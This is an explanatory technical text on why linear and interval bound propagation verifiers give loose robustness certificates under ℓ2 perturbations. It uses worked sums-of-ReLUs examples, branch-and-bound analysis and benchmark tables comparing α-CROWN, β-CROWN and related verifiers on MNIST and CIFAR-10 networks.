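The 2026 paper separates two ways a bound can become loose. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of reachable pre-activations with a larger, simpler set, such as a box. Functional loss comes from restricting which linear bounds the method may use over that simpler set, so even the best allowed bound is below the true minimum over the set.

In the sum of 100 ReLUs with ρ = 1, replacing the ball with the box lowers the minimum of f from −10 to −100, which is geometric loss. The linear function that the method finds also has a minimum of −100 over the box, so there is no functional loss.

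Chiu and colleagues state that this holds for α-CROWN on any single layer:

max over α of [min over z in the box of g(α)·z + h(α)] = min over z in the box of c·ReLU(z).

Over a box, each neuron can take its worst value regardless of the others, so we can consider one unstable neuron at a time. If its weight is negative, its worst value is at the upper limit, where the upper line meets the ReLU. If its weight is positive, the worst case is that the neuron is off and contributes zero, which the lower line with α = 0 matches exactly.

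This exactness holds only for one layer with fixed weights c, and it doesn't carry over to a stack of layers. Both minimisations also run over the box, although in an actual ℓ2 problem the pre-activations fill only part of it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues computed the best possible relaxation that treats each layer separately and ran it on deep ReLU networks. They concluded that such methods seem to face an inherent barrier, however well one optimises them.

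The geometric loss depends on the shape of the reachable set. The 2026 paper considers an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons and have half-lengths d₁, …, dₙ. The corners of the enclosing box are at distance ‖d‖₂ from the centre, while the furthest point of the ellipsoid is at distance ‖d‖∞, the largest half-length. The ratio of these distances, ‖d‖₂/‖d‖∞, is √n for a ball.

For other ellipsoids, the ratio can understate the loss. Suppose one of 100 half-lengths is 10 and the rest are 1. The box's corners are then only 1.4 times as far from the center as the ellipsoid's farthest point. But in the sum of ReLUs, the box offset is −½‖d‖₁ = −54.5, nearly eight times as large in magnitude as the best offset over the ellipsoid, −½‖d‖₂ ≈ −7.1. This is because the long axis dominates the distance to a corner, while the box offset adds up the ranges of all 100 neurons.

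### Why doesn't the same thing happen under ℓ∞?

The usual explanation, which Chiu and colleagues give, is that bound propagation works well for ℓ∞ because the perturbation set is already a box, so enclosing it in a box loses nothing. This is strictly true only when the pre-activations are the input values themselves, or when each depends on inputs that no other neuron uses, because a layer that mixes its inputs turns the box into a different shape.

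In the following example, linear bound propagation is looser over an ℓ∞ ball than over an ℓ2 ball. Two neurons have pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the margin is again minus the sum of their ReLUs. If x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, but they can't both be 2 because that would require x₁ = 2. The true minimum margin is −2, and linear bound propagation gives −3. If the inputs instead lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the true minimum is still −2 and the method gives −2.41.

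Wider layers can behave in the same way. One example is a layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons, where every weight is 1/8 or −1/8 and the signs are arranged so that the layer preserves Euclidean length. Under ℓ∞ with radius ρ, each neuron has limits −8ρ and 8ρ, so the corners of the enclosing box are 64ρ from its centre, but no reachable point is further than 8ρ. Under ℓ2 with the same radius, each neuron has limits −ρ and ρ, so the corners are 8ρ from the centre, but no reachable point is further than ρ. Under both norms, the corners are 8 times as far from the centre as the furthest reachable point, which is a factor of √n for n neurons.

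*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) studies a related loss, in which layer-by-layer intervals become wider than the exact ones. It defines a network's tightness as the exact width divided by the layer-by-layer width. A network with no negative weights has a tightness of 1 for every input box, because setting all the input values to their upper limits takes every neuron to its upper limit at once. An ℓ2 ball contains no point where all the input values are at their upper limits. The sum of ReLUs without its minus sign has only non-negative weights, but interval propagation still overstates its maximum over the ball by a factor of √n.

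Comparing the box with the ball shows why ℓ2 bounds are loose, but for densely connected layers it doesn't by itself show why ℓ∞ bounds should be much tighter. The reason is clearer for convolutional networks.

### What convolutions add

When a verifier computes the bounds of a neuron in the first convolutional layer, it assumes the attacker puts the whole budget ρ into the one patch that the neuron depends on. These bounds are correct for that neuron alone. But the verifier does the same for every other patch, so its box includes points where an attacker has used the full budget on all of them at once.

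CNN-A, one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2025 experiments, starts with 4 × 4 filters that move two pixels at a time, so we can choose 64 patches that don't overlap. To bring one neuron per patch to its limit at once, an attacker would need √64 = 8 times the permitted radius. Under ℓ∞, each pixel can change by the full radius regardless of the others, so a single image can take all 64 neurons to their limits together, and the box is exact for these neurons.

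The effect on the bound follows from the sum of ReLUs. Suppose 64 neurons apply the same filter w to separate patches, each has a pre-activation of zero on the original image, and the margin is the negative of the sum of their ReLUs.

| Perturbation, radius ρ | True minimum | Linear bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −64ρ‖w‖₁ | −64ρ‖w‖₁, exact |
| ℓ2 | −8ρ‖w‖₂ | −36ρ‖w‖₂, 4.5 times too low |

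The network and the method are the same in both rows. Real layers are more complicated because their patches overlap and several filters act on each patch. Neurons that share pixels can also conflict under ℓ∞, as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ do. Under ℓ2, however, even neurons that share no pixels conflict, and most pairs of first-layer neurons in a large image share none.

This may partly explain why, in the CNN-Cert results, ℓ2 certificates lagged much further behind attacks than ℓ∞ ones on five convolutional networks but not on a fully connected one. The fully connected network is also far smaller, so we can't separate the effect of patches from that of width. CNN-Cert's convolutional form doesn't reduce the loss, because the method still computes a separate range for every neuron.

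### How would interval training do under ℓ2?

Interval propagation makes even less use of the ball. The general-norm version in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) uses the dual norm only for the first layer's bounds, and later layers combine intervals as if the perturbation set were a box. If a second-layer neuron sums m always-active first-layer neurons that read separate input patches, its computed interval widens in proportion to m, while its true range widens in proportion to √m. Linear bound propagation finds the true range in this case because it carries the linear function back to the input.

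Interval propagation matters here mainly because researchers use it to train networks. Training against interval bounds works surprisingly well for large ℓ∞ perturbations, which raises the question of whether it would also work for ℓ2. In an appendix to *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) use published ℓ∞ results to estimate how well ℓ2 interval training could do. All the experiments in the paper use ℓ∞, so they did not test this estimate by training a network for ℓ2.

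Interval propagation treats the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms differently only in the first layer. For ℓ2 with radius ε, a first-layer interval extends ε‖w‖₂ on each side of its centre. For ℓ∞ with radius ε∞, it extends ε∞‖w‖₁. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so ‖w‖₁ is at most √27 ≈ 5.2 times ‖w‖₂. If ε∞ = ε/5.2, the ℓ∞ intervals are therefore never wider than the ℓ2 intervals. Any image that interval propagation certifies for ℓ2 at radius ε is also certified for ℓ∞ at radius ε/5.2, so the certified ℓ2 accuracy cannot exceed the certified ℓ∞ accuracy at these radii.

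Zhu and colleagues then look up the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 that interval training had reached at nearby ℓ∞ radii.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius that is no harder | Interval training at nearby ℓ∞ radii | Other methods at the same ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.048 | 33.06% at 0.031, 23.20% at 0.063 | 61%, randomized smoothing |
| 36/255 | 6.93/255 | 50.02% at 2/255, 33.06% at 8/255 | 51.09%, convex relaxation |

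At radius 0.25, interval training should fall at least 28 to 38 percentage points short of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The two methods are not directly comparable, because randomized smoothing's certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty. At radius 36/255, the shortfall is between 1 and 18 points, and Zhu and colleagues expect it to be much closer to 18, because 6.93 is much closer to 8 than to 2.

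The inequality between the two norms holds for any given network, but these figures depend on how good ℓ∞ interval training was in 2020, and a better training method would raise the ceiling. The conclusion also depends on the small filters. If the first layer were fully connected, each neuron would have 3,072 weights and the conversion factor would be about 55. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 would then be no easier than an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255, and the ceiling would be too high to rule out much.

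The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 comes from matching the volume of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. But for interval training on a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters, the same ℓ2 radius is at least as hard as an ℓ∞ radius of 6.93/255.

Linear bound propagation describes neurons one at a time, but it can still certify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images at a standard ℓ2 radius if the network was trained on its bounds. The 51.09% in the table comes from training with a convex relaxation, using random projections to save memory. Zhu and colleagues note that the relaxation's objective is the same as Fast-Lin's. The √n loss arises only at unstable neurons, and training can favour weights that keep this loss small.

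Another option is to keep the ball as well as the box, as in box constraint propagation (BCP), a training method that Lee, Lee and Park (2020) introduced in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*. According to *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), BCP carries both sets through every layer except the last, then finds the worst class scores over the points that lie in both. The ball excludes the distant corners of the box, and the box cuts off parts of the ball where a neuron's own limits are tighter. Lee and colleagues report a tighter enclosure than a global Lipschitz bound gives. BCP combines the two sets only when it computes the final scores, whereas SDP-CROWN uses the ball earlier, to raise the offset h at each ReLU layer.

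## Why do the bounds loosen faster as the perturbation radius grows?

Enclosing a ball in a box loosens the bound by the same factor at every radius. For the sum of 100 ReLUs centred at zero, the linear bound is 5.5 times the true minimum whether ρ is 0.01 or 100, because both are proportional to ρ. The box therefore can't be the only reason why a verifier that does well at a small radius certifies almost nothing at a radius a few times larger.

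Around an ordinary image, most neurons are clearly on or clearly off, and the verifier can prove this if the ball is small enough. When the ball contains only a single input, every neuron is stable and the linear bounds are exact, as *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) points out. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable, the triangle around each unstable neuron gets larger, and the errors from one layer widen the limits in the next.

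### When does a neuron become unstable?

A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b has limits w·x̂ + b ± ρ‖w‖₂. These limits contain zero on the inside once

ρ > |w·x̂ + b| / ‖w‖₂.

The right-hand side is the distance from the image to the nearest input at which the neuron switches. Each neuron has its own threshold, so the number of unstable neurons is a step function of the radius. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* also describes this number as a step function, and adds that it rises quickly in large networks.

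In the first layer, every neuron that the verifier counts as unstable does switch somewhere in the ball. In later layers, the pre-activation bounds are loose, so the verifier may count a neuron as unstable even though no permitted input can switch it.

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) measured the number of unstable neurons on CIFAR-10 and on a synthetic dataset of concentric spheres. On both, the number rose with the perturbation budget and was higher when the data lay closer to the decision boundary. According to the paper, this number is a good indicator of how loose a relaxation is.

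The share of unstable neurons may still be small. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* cites about 1% for the networks and ℓ∞ radii that researchers typically study. No comparable figure is available for the ℓ2 experiments. But even 1% of the 62,464 ReLUs in ConvLarge, the largest CIFAR-10 network in the 2025 experiments, would be about 625 neurons.

### How fast does each triangle grow?

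Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, measure the error of a linear approximation by the triangle's largest gap, −lu/(u − l). If a neuron's interval has centre m and half-width r, the gap is

(r² − m²)/(2r), for r > |m|.

The triangle's height is zero at the threshold r = |m|. Just beyond the threshold, the height grows as fast as r, but its growth then slows toward half that rate as the height approaches r/2. So a single triangle's growth doesn't accelerate after the initial kink.

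The acceleration comes from adding up the gaps of many neurons with different thresholds. Suppose a first layer has 100 neurons whose weight vectors have length 1, and their pre-activations on the original image are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At a radius ρ below 1, about 100ρ of them are unstable, with an average gap of ρ/3, so the gaps add up to about 100ρ²/3. Doubling the radius doubles both the number of unstable neurons and their average gap, so the total quadruples. Once every neuron is unstable, their number can't increase, and the total gap grows roughly in proportion to the radius.

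### An example with a threshold

An extreme case is a layer in which all the neurons have the same threshold. Consider the sum

S(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀ − 1), with ‖x‖₂ ≤ ρ,

and suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on it, as it would if S counted against the correct class.

Each pre-activation has limits −ρ − 1 and ρ − 1. Up to ρ = 1 the upper limit is not positive, so the verifier proves that every neuron is off and gives the exact answer, zero. Beyond that, all 100 neurons are unstable. The upper line for neuron i is (ρ − 1)(xᵢ + ρ)/(2ρ), and adding up the lines gives

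S(x) ≤ (ρ − 1)/(2ρ) · (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ + 100ρ).

The sum x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ is at most 10ρ in the ball, so the bound is 55(ρ − 1). Optimising the slopes α does not change this bound, because an upper bound on S uses only the upper lines.

An attacker who wants a large S must choose how many neurons to switch on. Spreading the perturbation evenly over k inputs sets each to ρ/√k and gives S = ρ√k − k. Up to a radius of about 2.41, the attacker does best by perturbing a single input, which gives S = ρ − 1. At ρ = 4, the best choice is to set four inputs to 2 each, which gives S = 4.

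| Radius ρ | Most neurons that one input can switch on | True maximum of S | Linear bound | Bound ÷ true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | exact |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 165 | 41 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 1,045 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 5,445 | 6.1 |

The verifier's upper bound is exact until the radius passes 1, when it immediately becomes 55 times too high. Its bounds on the neurons allow all 100 to switch on together, even though this requires an input more than 10 from the centre. The ratio then falls towards 5.5, its value for the sum without thresholds, because the offset of 1 hardly matters at a very large radius. The absolute error keeps growing, from 27 at ρ = 1.5 to 161 at ρ = 4 and 4,545 at ρ = 100.

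The absolute error determines whether the verifier can certify an image. Suppose the margin is 5 − S(x). It stays positive up to a radius of √20, about 4.47, but the verifier can prove this only up to 1.09. If the margin starts at 10 instead of 5, the true radius rises to 6.32 and the certified one to 1.18. Beyond the threshold, each extra unit of margin raises the certified radius by only 1/55, so a network with much more confident predictions would have only slightly larger certified radii.

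In the case with a margin of 5, the certified radius is about a quarter of the true one, which is within the usual range for real networks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that the tightest LP verifier that relaxes each neuron separately usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

The example also shows that the unstable-neuron count is a limited indicator of the error. The count is 100 at both ρ = 1.01 and ρ = 100, while the error grows from about half a unit to several thousand.

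### How do errors compound across layers?

If we add a second-layer neuron, ReLU(S(x) − 1), to the example, it stays off for every input up to ρ = 2, because S never exceeds 1 within that radius. But the verifier's upper bound on S is 55(ρ − 1), which exceeds 1 once ρ passes 1.018. Beyond that radius, the verifier can no longer prove that the neuron is off. At ρ = 1.5, its upper bound on the neuron's output is 26.5, although the true output is always zero. If the margin subtracts the outputs of ten such neurons, the lower bound on the margin falls by 265.

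A layer with evenly spread thresholds behaves less abruptly. Suppose the 100 first-layer neurons from before have weight vectors at right angles to one another. Each of 100 second-layer neurons has weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and the centres of their intervals are also spread evenly between −1 and 1. The table shows results for this idealised network with Fast-Lin's parallel lines.

| Radius ρ | Unstable neurons, layer 1 | Sum of gaps, layer 1 | Half-width of limits, layer 2 | Unstable neurons, layer 2 | Sum of gaps, layer 2 |
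|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 5.3 | 0.53 | 53 | 9.4 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 21 | 1.55 | 100 | 67 |

Each doubling of the radius multiplies the sum of gaps by 4 in the first layer and by 5.6 to 7.1 in the second. The second layer's limits widen because the input can move further, which adds an amount roughly proportional to ρ, and because the first layer's gaps add an amount proportional to ρ². The gaps contribute about a fifth of the half-width at ρ = 0.1 and more than two thirds at ρ = 0.8.

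No second-layer pre-activation in this network can change by more than ρ, because neither the weights nor the ReLUs increase distances. At a radius of 0.8, the verifier's half-width of 1.55 is nearly twice the largest possible change. α-CROWN could tighten these bounds somewhat by adjusting the lower lines, but the gaps between the upper lines and the ReLUs would remain.

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, proves a general version of this accounting. For a verifier that uses parallel lines, the gap between its final bound and the true minimum is at most a sum over the unstable neurons in all layers. Each neuron's term is its triangle's gap times the absolute value of its coefficient in the backward pass. Tang states the result for ℓ∞, but it also applies to an ℓ2 ball because the proof requires only that the two linear bounds hold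 on the input set and differ by a constant.

The sum is only an upper limit on the error. In the thresholded example at ρ = 1.5, the sum is 41.7 and the actual error is 27. The sum is useful because it shows how the gaps in each layer contribute to the error. The coefficients depend on the weights of the later layers, so large weights late in the network magnify gaps from earlier layers. The gaps in later layers also already include the effect of earlier ones.

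Interval propagation also compounds errors. Liu and colleagues note that it evaluates each ReLU exactly on its interval, so the activations add no error, but that its errors can spread much faster from layer to layer. Linear bound propagation makes an error at every unstable ReLU, but these errors spread more slowly. Liu and colleagues find that interval propagation tends to give tighter limits in shallow or very narrow networks, and they compute both sets of limits for each neuron and keep the tighter. This adds little work, since the interval calculation takes time proportional to only Nn² for N layers of n neurons.

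Replacing the box with a better shape doesn't by itself stop errors from accumulating. The 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues represents the first layer's set of pre-activations exactly when the input set is an ℓ2 ball. In later layers it has to start from an approximation of the previous layer's outputs, so any error in that approximation carries over.

### What do the measured curves show?

The most direct measurements come from the 2025 paper. Chiu and colleagues plotted the average lower bound on the margin against the radius for the three networks on which they also measured the offsets: the small fully connected MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 networks ConvSmall and ConvLarge. Each point is again an average over ten images, and another curve shows the average margin that PGD reaches.

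α-CROWN's curve is extremely loose in almost all cases, and on ConvLarge it drops rapidly as the radius grows. On the MNIST network, the authors also ran LP-All, which solves an LP for every intermediate limit as well as for the margin. It improved on α-CROWN only marginally, so better optimisation of the same relaxation would not have flattened the curve much, in line with the barrier that Salman and colleagues described.

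When the radius is small enough that no neuron is unstable, the network is linear across the whole ball, so α-CROWN's bound is exact and falls linearly with the radius, at a rate equal to the norm of the margin's gradient. A bound that multiplies the layers' spectral norms also falls linearly, but at least as fast, because the gradient's norm can't exceed a Lipschitz constant. α-CROWN's bound is therefore at least as tight as the Lipschitz bound at first. Yet Chiu and colleagues report that the Lipschitz bound is tighter on all three of their networks, so α-CROWN's bound must drop below it at a fairly small radius. This happens more easily on their networks because all three were trained to have a small Lipschitz bound.

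A few very loose bounds can pull the average margin below zero while other bounds are still positive, so the average margin does not measure verified accuracy. The curves use only ten images per network, which makes them better evidence of how the margin declines than of the radius beyond which no image can be certified.

A second plot tracks the offset h. Without biases, which the paper's formulas omit, α-CROWN's offset starts at zero, and each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient lowers it by the size of that coefficient times the triangle's gap. The offset curve therefore measures the sum of gaps almost directly, though averaging over layers makes the measurement less precise.

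α-CROWN's sharp drop on ConvSmall and ConvLarge is consistent with growth in both the number of unstable neurons and their gaps. SDP-CROWN, which uses the same slopes but requires the bound to hold only over a ball at each layer, shows no such drop. This suggests that much of α-CROWN's decline comes from having to cover combinations of neuron values outside the ball, rather than from using linear bounds.

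Chiu and colleagues plot the offset for radii from 0 to 0.3. A radius of 0.3 is over three times the radius at which the paper measures ConvSmall's verified accuracy (24/255) and nearly ten times the one used for ConvLarge (8/255), but less than a third of the one used for the MNIST network (1.0). The MNIST network may show no sharp drop because it is small, with only 200 ReLUs, or because the plot ends too early.

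### Does NP-hardness make the loosening inevitable?

Chiu and colleagues (2025) argue that because verification is NP-hard, every method based on a convex relaxation must become loose for sufficiently large ℓ2 perturbations. But NP-hardness alone implies only that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give the exact minimum for every network, image and radius, so any tractable relaxation must be loose in some cases. It doesn't imply that the relaxation is loose on a particular network, or that it gets looser as the radius grows.

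Finding the smallest margin in a ball can be equally hard at every positive radius. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has margin c − (|a₁·x| + … + |aₙ·x|), where c is a constant and each absolute value takes two ReLUs, and the ball has radius ρ and is centred at zero. The largest value of the sum is ρ times the length of the longest vector of the form ±a₁ ± … ± aₙ. Choosing the signs is NP-hard, since it includes the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The radius only multiplies the answer, so it does not affect which signs are best.

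As the radius around an ordinary image grows, more neurons become unstable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that U unstable neurons, each with at most K linear pieces, allow at most K^U activation patterns. For ReLUs K is 2, so with ten unstable neurons a verifier could get an exact answer by solving a convex problem for each of the 1,024 patterns. With 100 there may be about 10³⁰ patterns. Verification is therefore easy at a small enough radius, but this is quickly no longer guaranteed as the radius grows.

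Chiu and colleagues point out that a bound needs to be tight only while the margin that PGD finds is still positive. At larger radii the network isn't robust, so there is nothing to prove and a loose bound does no harm. But α-CROWN becomes too loose well within the range where tightness matters. On ConvLarge at a radius of 8/255, PGD lowers the accuracy only from 74% to 72.5%, yet α-CROWN certifies almost nothing. Certification is still possible at radii where α-CROWN fails. On the MNIST ConvSmall network at radius 0.3, α-CROWN certifies no images, while SDP-CROWN certifies 81.5%, close to the attack upper bound of 84.5%.

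### What is proved about radius, width and depth?

Few theorems address how tightness changes with the radius, and those that do concern ℓ∞. Tang considers a single ReLU neuron without a bias, with weights w, on a random input whose entries are independent standard normal variables. For an ℓ∞ radius ε, the expected error of the lower bound is at least

(Φ(εκ) − ½) · ‖w‖₂ · (εκ − 1/(εκ)), where κ = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

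and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The formula says something only when ε exceeds 1/κ. For 784 inputs with equal weights, κ is 28, and the guaranteed error is 1.2‖w‖₂ at a radius of 0.1 and 2.7‖w‖₂ at 0.2, slightly more than double.

Repeating the proof for an ℓ2 ball replaces εκ with ρ, which makes the guarantee vacuous for any radius up to 1. More importantly, the result depends on Fast-Lin's lower line, which goes below zero even though a ReLU's output is never negative. α-CROWN can set α = 0, which makes its lower bound on a single unstable neuron exact. α-CROWN therefore doesn't have the weakness the theorem describes, and its bounds loosen when the verifier combines several neurons.

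The same limitation applies to Tang's result on depth, which describes a "phase transition" in the error. The network has d neurons in every layer, no biases, and all weights equal to 1/dᵖ. As the network gets deeper, the error approaches zero if p is greater than 1 and grows without limit if p is less than 1. With 100 neurons per layer, weights of 0.001 shrink the error tenfold at each layer, and weights of 0.1 multiply it by ten.

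All of this error comes from the first layer. Its outputs can't be negative, and neither can the weights, so every later neuron is always active and only rescales its input. But the later layers rescale the network's true output by the same factor, so the error relative to the output doesn't change with depth. Setting α = 0 for the unstable first-layer neurons would remove the error. The result does show that an absolute error in an early layer can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the size of the later weights.

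*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* gives sharper results for interval propagation on how tightness depends on a network's width and depth. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and d₁ hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected width of the exact output interval to that of the layer-by-layer interval is about √(π/(2d₁)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. The ratio shrinks as d₁ grows because random positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so their sum grows like √d₁, while interval propagation adds their absolute values, and that sum grows like d₁.

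The losses multiply as layers are added. For L layers that are each at least 500 neurons wide, the ratio is at most 0.056^⌊L/2⌋, which is about 0.003 for four layers and 0.0002 for six. In experiments on random ReLU networks, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

These theorems cannot apply to linear bound propagation, which is exact on a linear network of any width or depth. They also don't depend on the radius, because in a linear network the widths of the exact and layer-by-layer bounds grow in proportion. A measurement on a small MNIST network suggests that this is nearly true of ReLU networks as well. The tightness computed in the limit of zero radius was within 0.5% of the exact value, on average, for ℓ∞ radii up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1. Interval propagation is thus loose even at very small radii and stays about equally loose over this range,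 whereas linear bound propagation is exact at very small radii and loosens as neurons become unstable.

The radius used in training also affects how tight the bounds are, because it changes the weights. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, training with interval bounds gave a tightness of 0.80 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255. Training against PGD attacks gave 0.001 and 0.007. A network trained for a larger radius can therefore have tighter bounds, even though any one network's linear bounds get looser as the radius grows. But the larger training radius also reduced accuracy, from 63.0% to 42.2% with interval training.

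In networks of 3 to 13 layers trained with interval bounds at 2/255, tightness fell rapidly with depth up to seven layers and then rose. Certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers. Making the networks wider instead of deeper improved this accuracy steadily, but with diminishing gains.

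## How much do these verifiers certify in experiments, and do search and cutting planes help?

At ℓ2 radii where attacks rarely succeed, α-CROWN certifies few images on most networks and almost none on the largest. Adding search helps a lot on the smallest network and hardly at all on the largest. In their 2025 and 2026 papers, Chiu and colleagues ran the same family of verifiers on fourteen networks.

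### The 2025 benchmark

Chiu and colleagues took nine network designs from earlier papers, three for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, and retrained them all to have a small Lipschitz constant. They wanted networks robust enough under ℓ2 for a meaningful comparison of verifiers. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, then trained a fresh copy to reproduce its outputs while penalising the copy's spectral norm. This lowers accuracy. The retrained MNIST ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of images correctly, compared with 98.5% for a network with the same layers and ordinary training.

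The experiments used the first 200 test images of each dataset, so each image accounts for half a percentage point. Besides α-CROWN, the table covers four related verifiers. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, with a limit of 300 seconds. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes to β-CROWN. LP-All gives the triangle relaxation to a convex solver instead of propagating linear bounds. A dash means LP-All would have taken too long.

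| Network and radius | Convolutional + linear layers | ReLUs | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | LP-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 0 + 3 | 200 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 41% | 38% | 9% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 2 + 2 | 4,804 | 84.5% | 0% | 16% | 19.5% | 17% | 10% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 4 + 3 | 48,064 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 2 + 2 | 6,244 | 55.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | – |
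| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 2 + 2 | 16,634 | 59.5% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 2 + 3 | 2,568 | 47% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 36% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 2 + 2 | 4,852 | 52.5% | 6% | 17.5% | 18% | 18% | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 4 + 2 | 6,756 | 50.5% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 31% | 31.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 4 + 3 | 62,464 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | – |

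The ReLU counts follow from the layer sizes. For CNN-B, the calculation includes a padding step that only the 2026 paper lists, because the layers don't fit together without it. A caption in the 2025 paper shows six convolutional layers for the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, but the paper's list of layers has four, and the stated parameter count matches that list.

On ConvLarge, the attack fails on 145 of the 200 images. α-CROWN certifies 5 of them, and the search-based verifiers certify 10 to 12. On the MNIST ConvLarge, the attack fails on 168 images, but none of the four verifiers certifies any. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error from using only 200 images. Weak attacks don't explain most of the gap either, since SDP-CROWN certifies 63.5% of images on the first network and 79.5% on the second.

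### How branch and bound works

Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where the neuron is on and outputs its pre-activation z, and one where it is off and outputs 0. Knowing the sign of z removes that neuron's error. The verifier computes a new bound for each subproblem, and if a bound is still negative, it splits another neuron in that subproblem. The search ends when every remaining bound is positive, when the verifier finds an adversarial example, or when time runs out.

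Splitting neurons into on and off cases makes the bound exact for the earlier example, f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a ball of radius 1 centred at zero. The true minimum is −1.41, but linear bound propagation gives −1.71. The verifier splits the first neuron, which gives a bound of −1 when it is off and −1.62 when it is on. It then splits the second neuron in the on case, which gives −1.41 when both neurons are on and −1 when only the first is. The lowest bound over the three remaining subproblems is −1.41.

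A split also rules out part of the ball, and a verifier should use this. Suppose the backward pass gives the bound g·x + h on the margin, and the split neuron is in the first layer with pre-activation w·x + b. In the subproblem where it is off, w·x + b ≤ 0. Adding a nonpositive quantity can only lower the bound, so for any β ≥ 0,

margin ≥ g·x + h + β(w·x + b).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is

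(g + βw)·x̂ + h + βb − ρ‖g + βw‖₂.

β-CROWN chooses β to make this as high as possible, using the same kind of gradient steps that α-CROWN uses for the slopes. If the neuron is on, the sign of the added term changes. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the term enters when the backward pass reaches that layer. Each split adds one number to optimise, so the verifier never has to call a general-purpose solver, and a GPU can process many subproblems at once.

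### Why does the search run out of time?

Every split can double the number of subproblems. How many splits a verifier needs depends on how far its first bound is from being positive, and this distance grows quickly with the radius. The sum of 100 ReLUs shows how bad this can get. Let the margin be

20 − [ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀)], with ‖x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Its true minimum at radius ρ is 20 − 10ρ, which is positive for ρ < 2. When m neurons are still unsplit, linear bound propagation can only prove that the sum is at most ρ(m + √m)/2, even in the easiest case, where all the other neurons are off. At radius 1, this bound is below 20 only if m is at most 34, so every branch of the search needs at least 66 splits.

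| Radius ρ | True minimum margin | Bound before any split | Splits needed on every branch | Subproblems, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 16 | −2 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 15 | −7.5 | 29 | about 500 million |
| 1 | 10 | −35 | 66 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |

Certification needs no search at radius 0.3 but is practically infeasible at 0.5, although the true margin falls only from 17 to 15. Recomputing the neurons' limits after each split wouldn't help here, because knowing the sign of one input doesn't stop an attacker from using the whole perturbation budget on another.

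Trained networks are usually easier to search than this example, because some neurons matter much more than others and the verifier can split those first. But in the benchmark, search closes less of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack upper bound as networks grow. The best search-based verifier closes 75% of it on the MLP, which has 200 ReLUs, and 51% on CNN-C, which has about 2,600. It closes 23% to 32% on the four networks with 4,800 to 6,800 ReLUs, and about 5% or less on the three with more than 16,000. Each subproblem also takes longer on a larger network, so the search processes fewer before the time limit. The radii, training and accuracy of these networks differ too, so size may not be the only cause.

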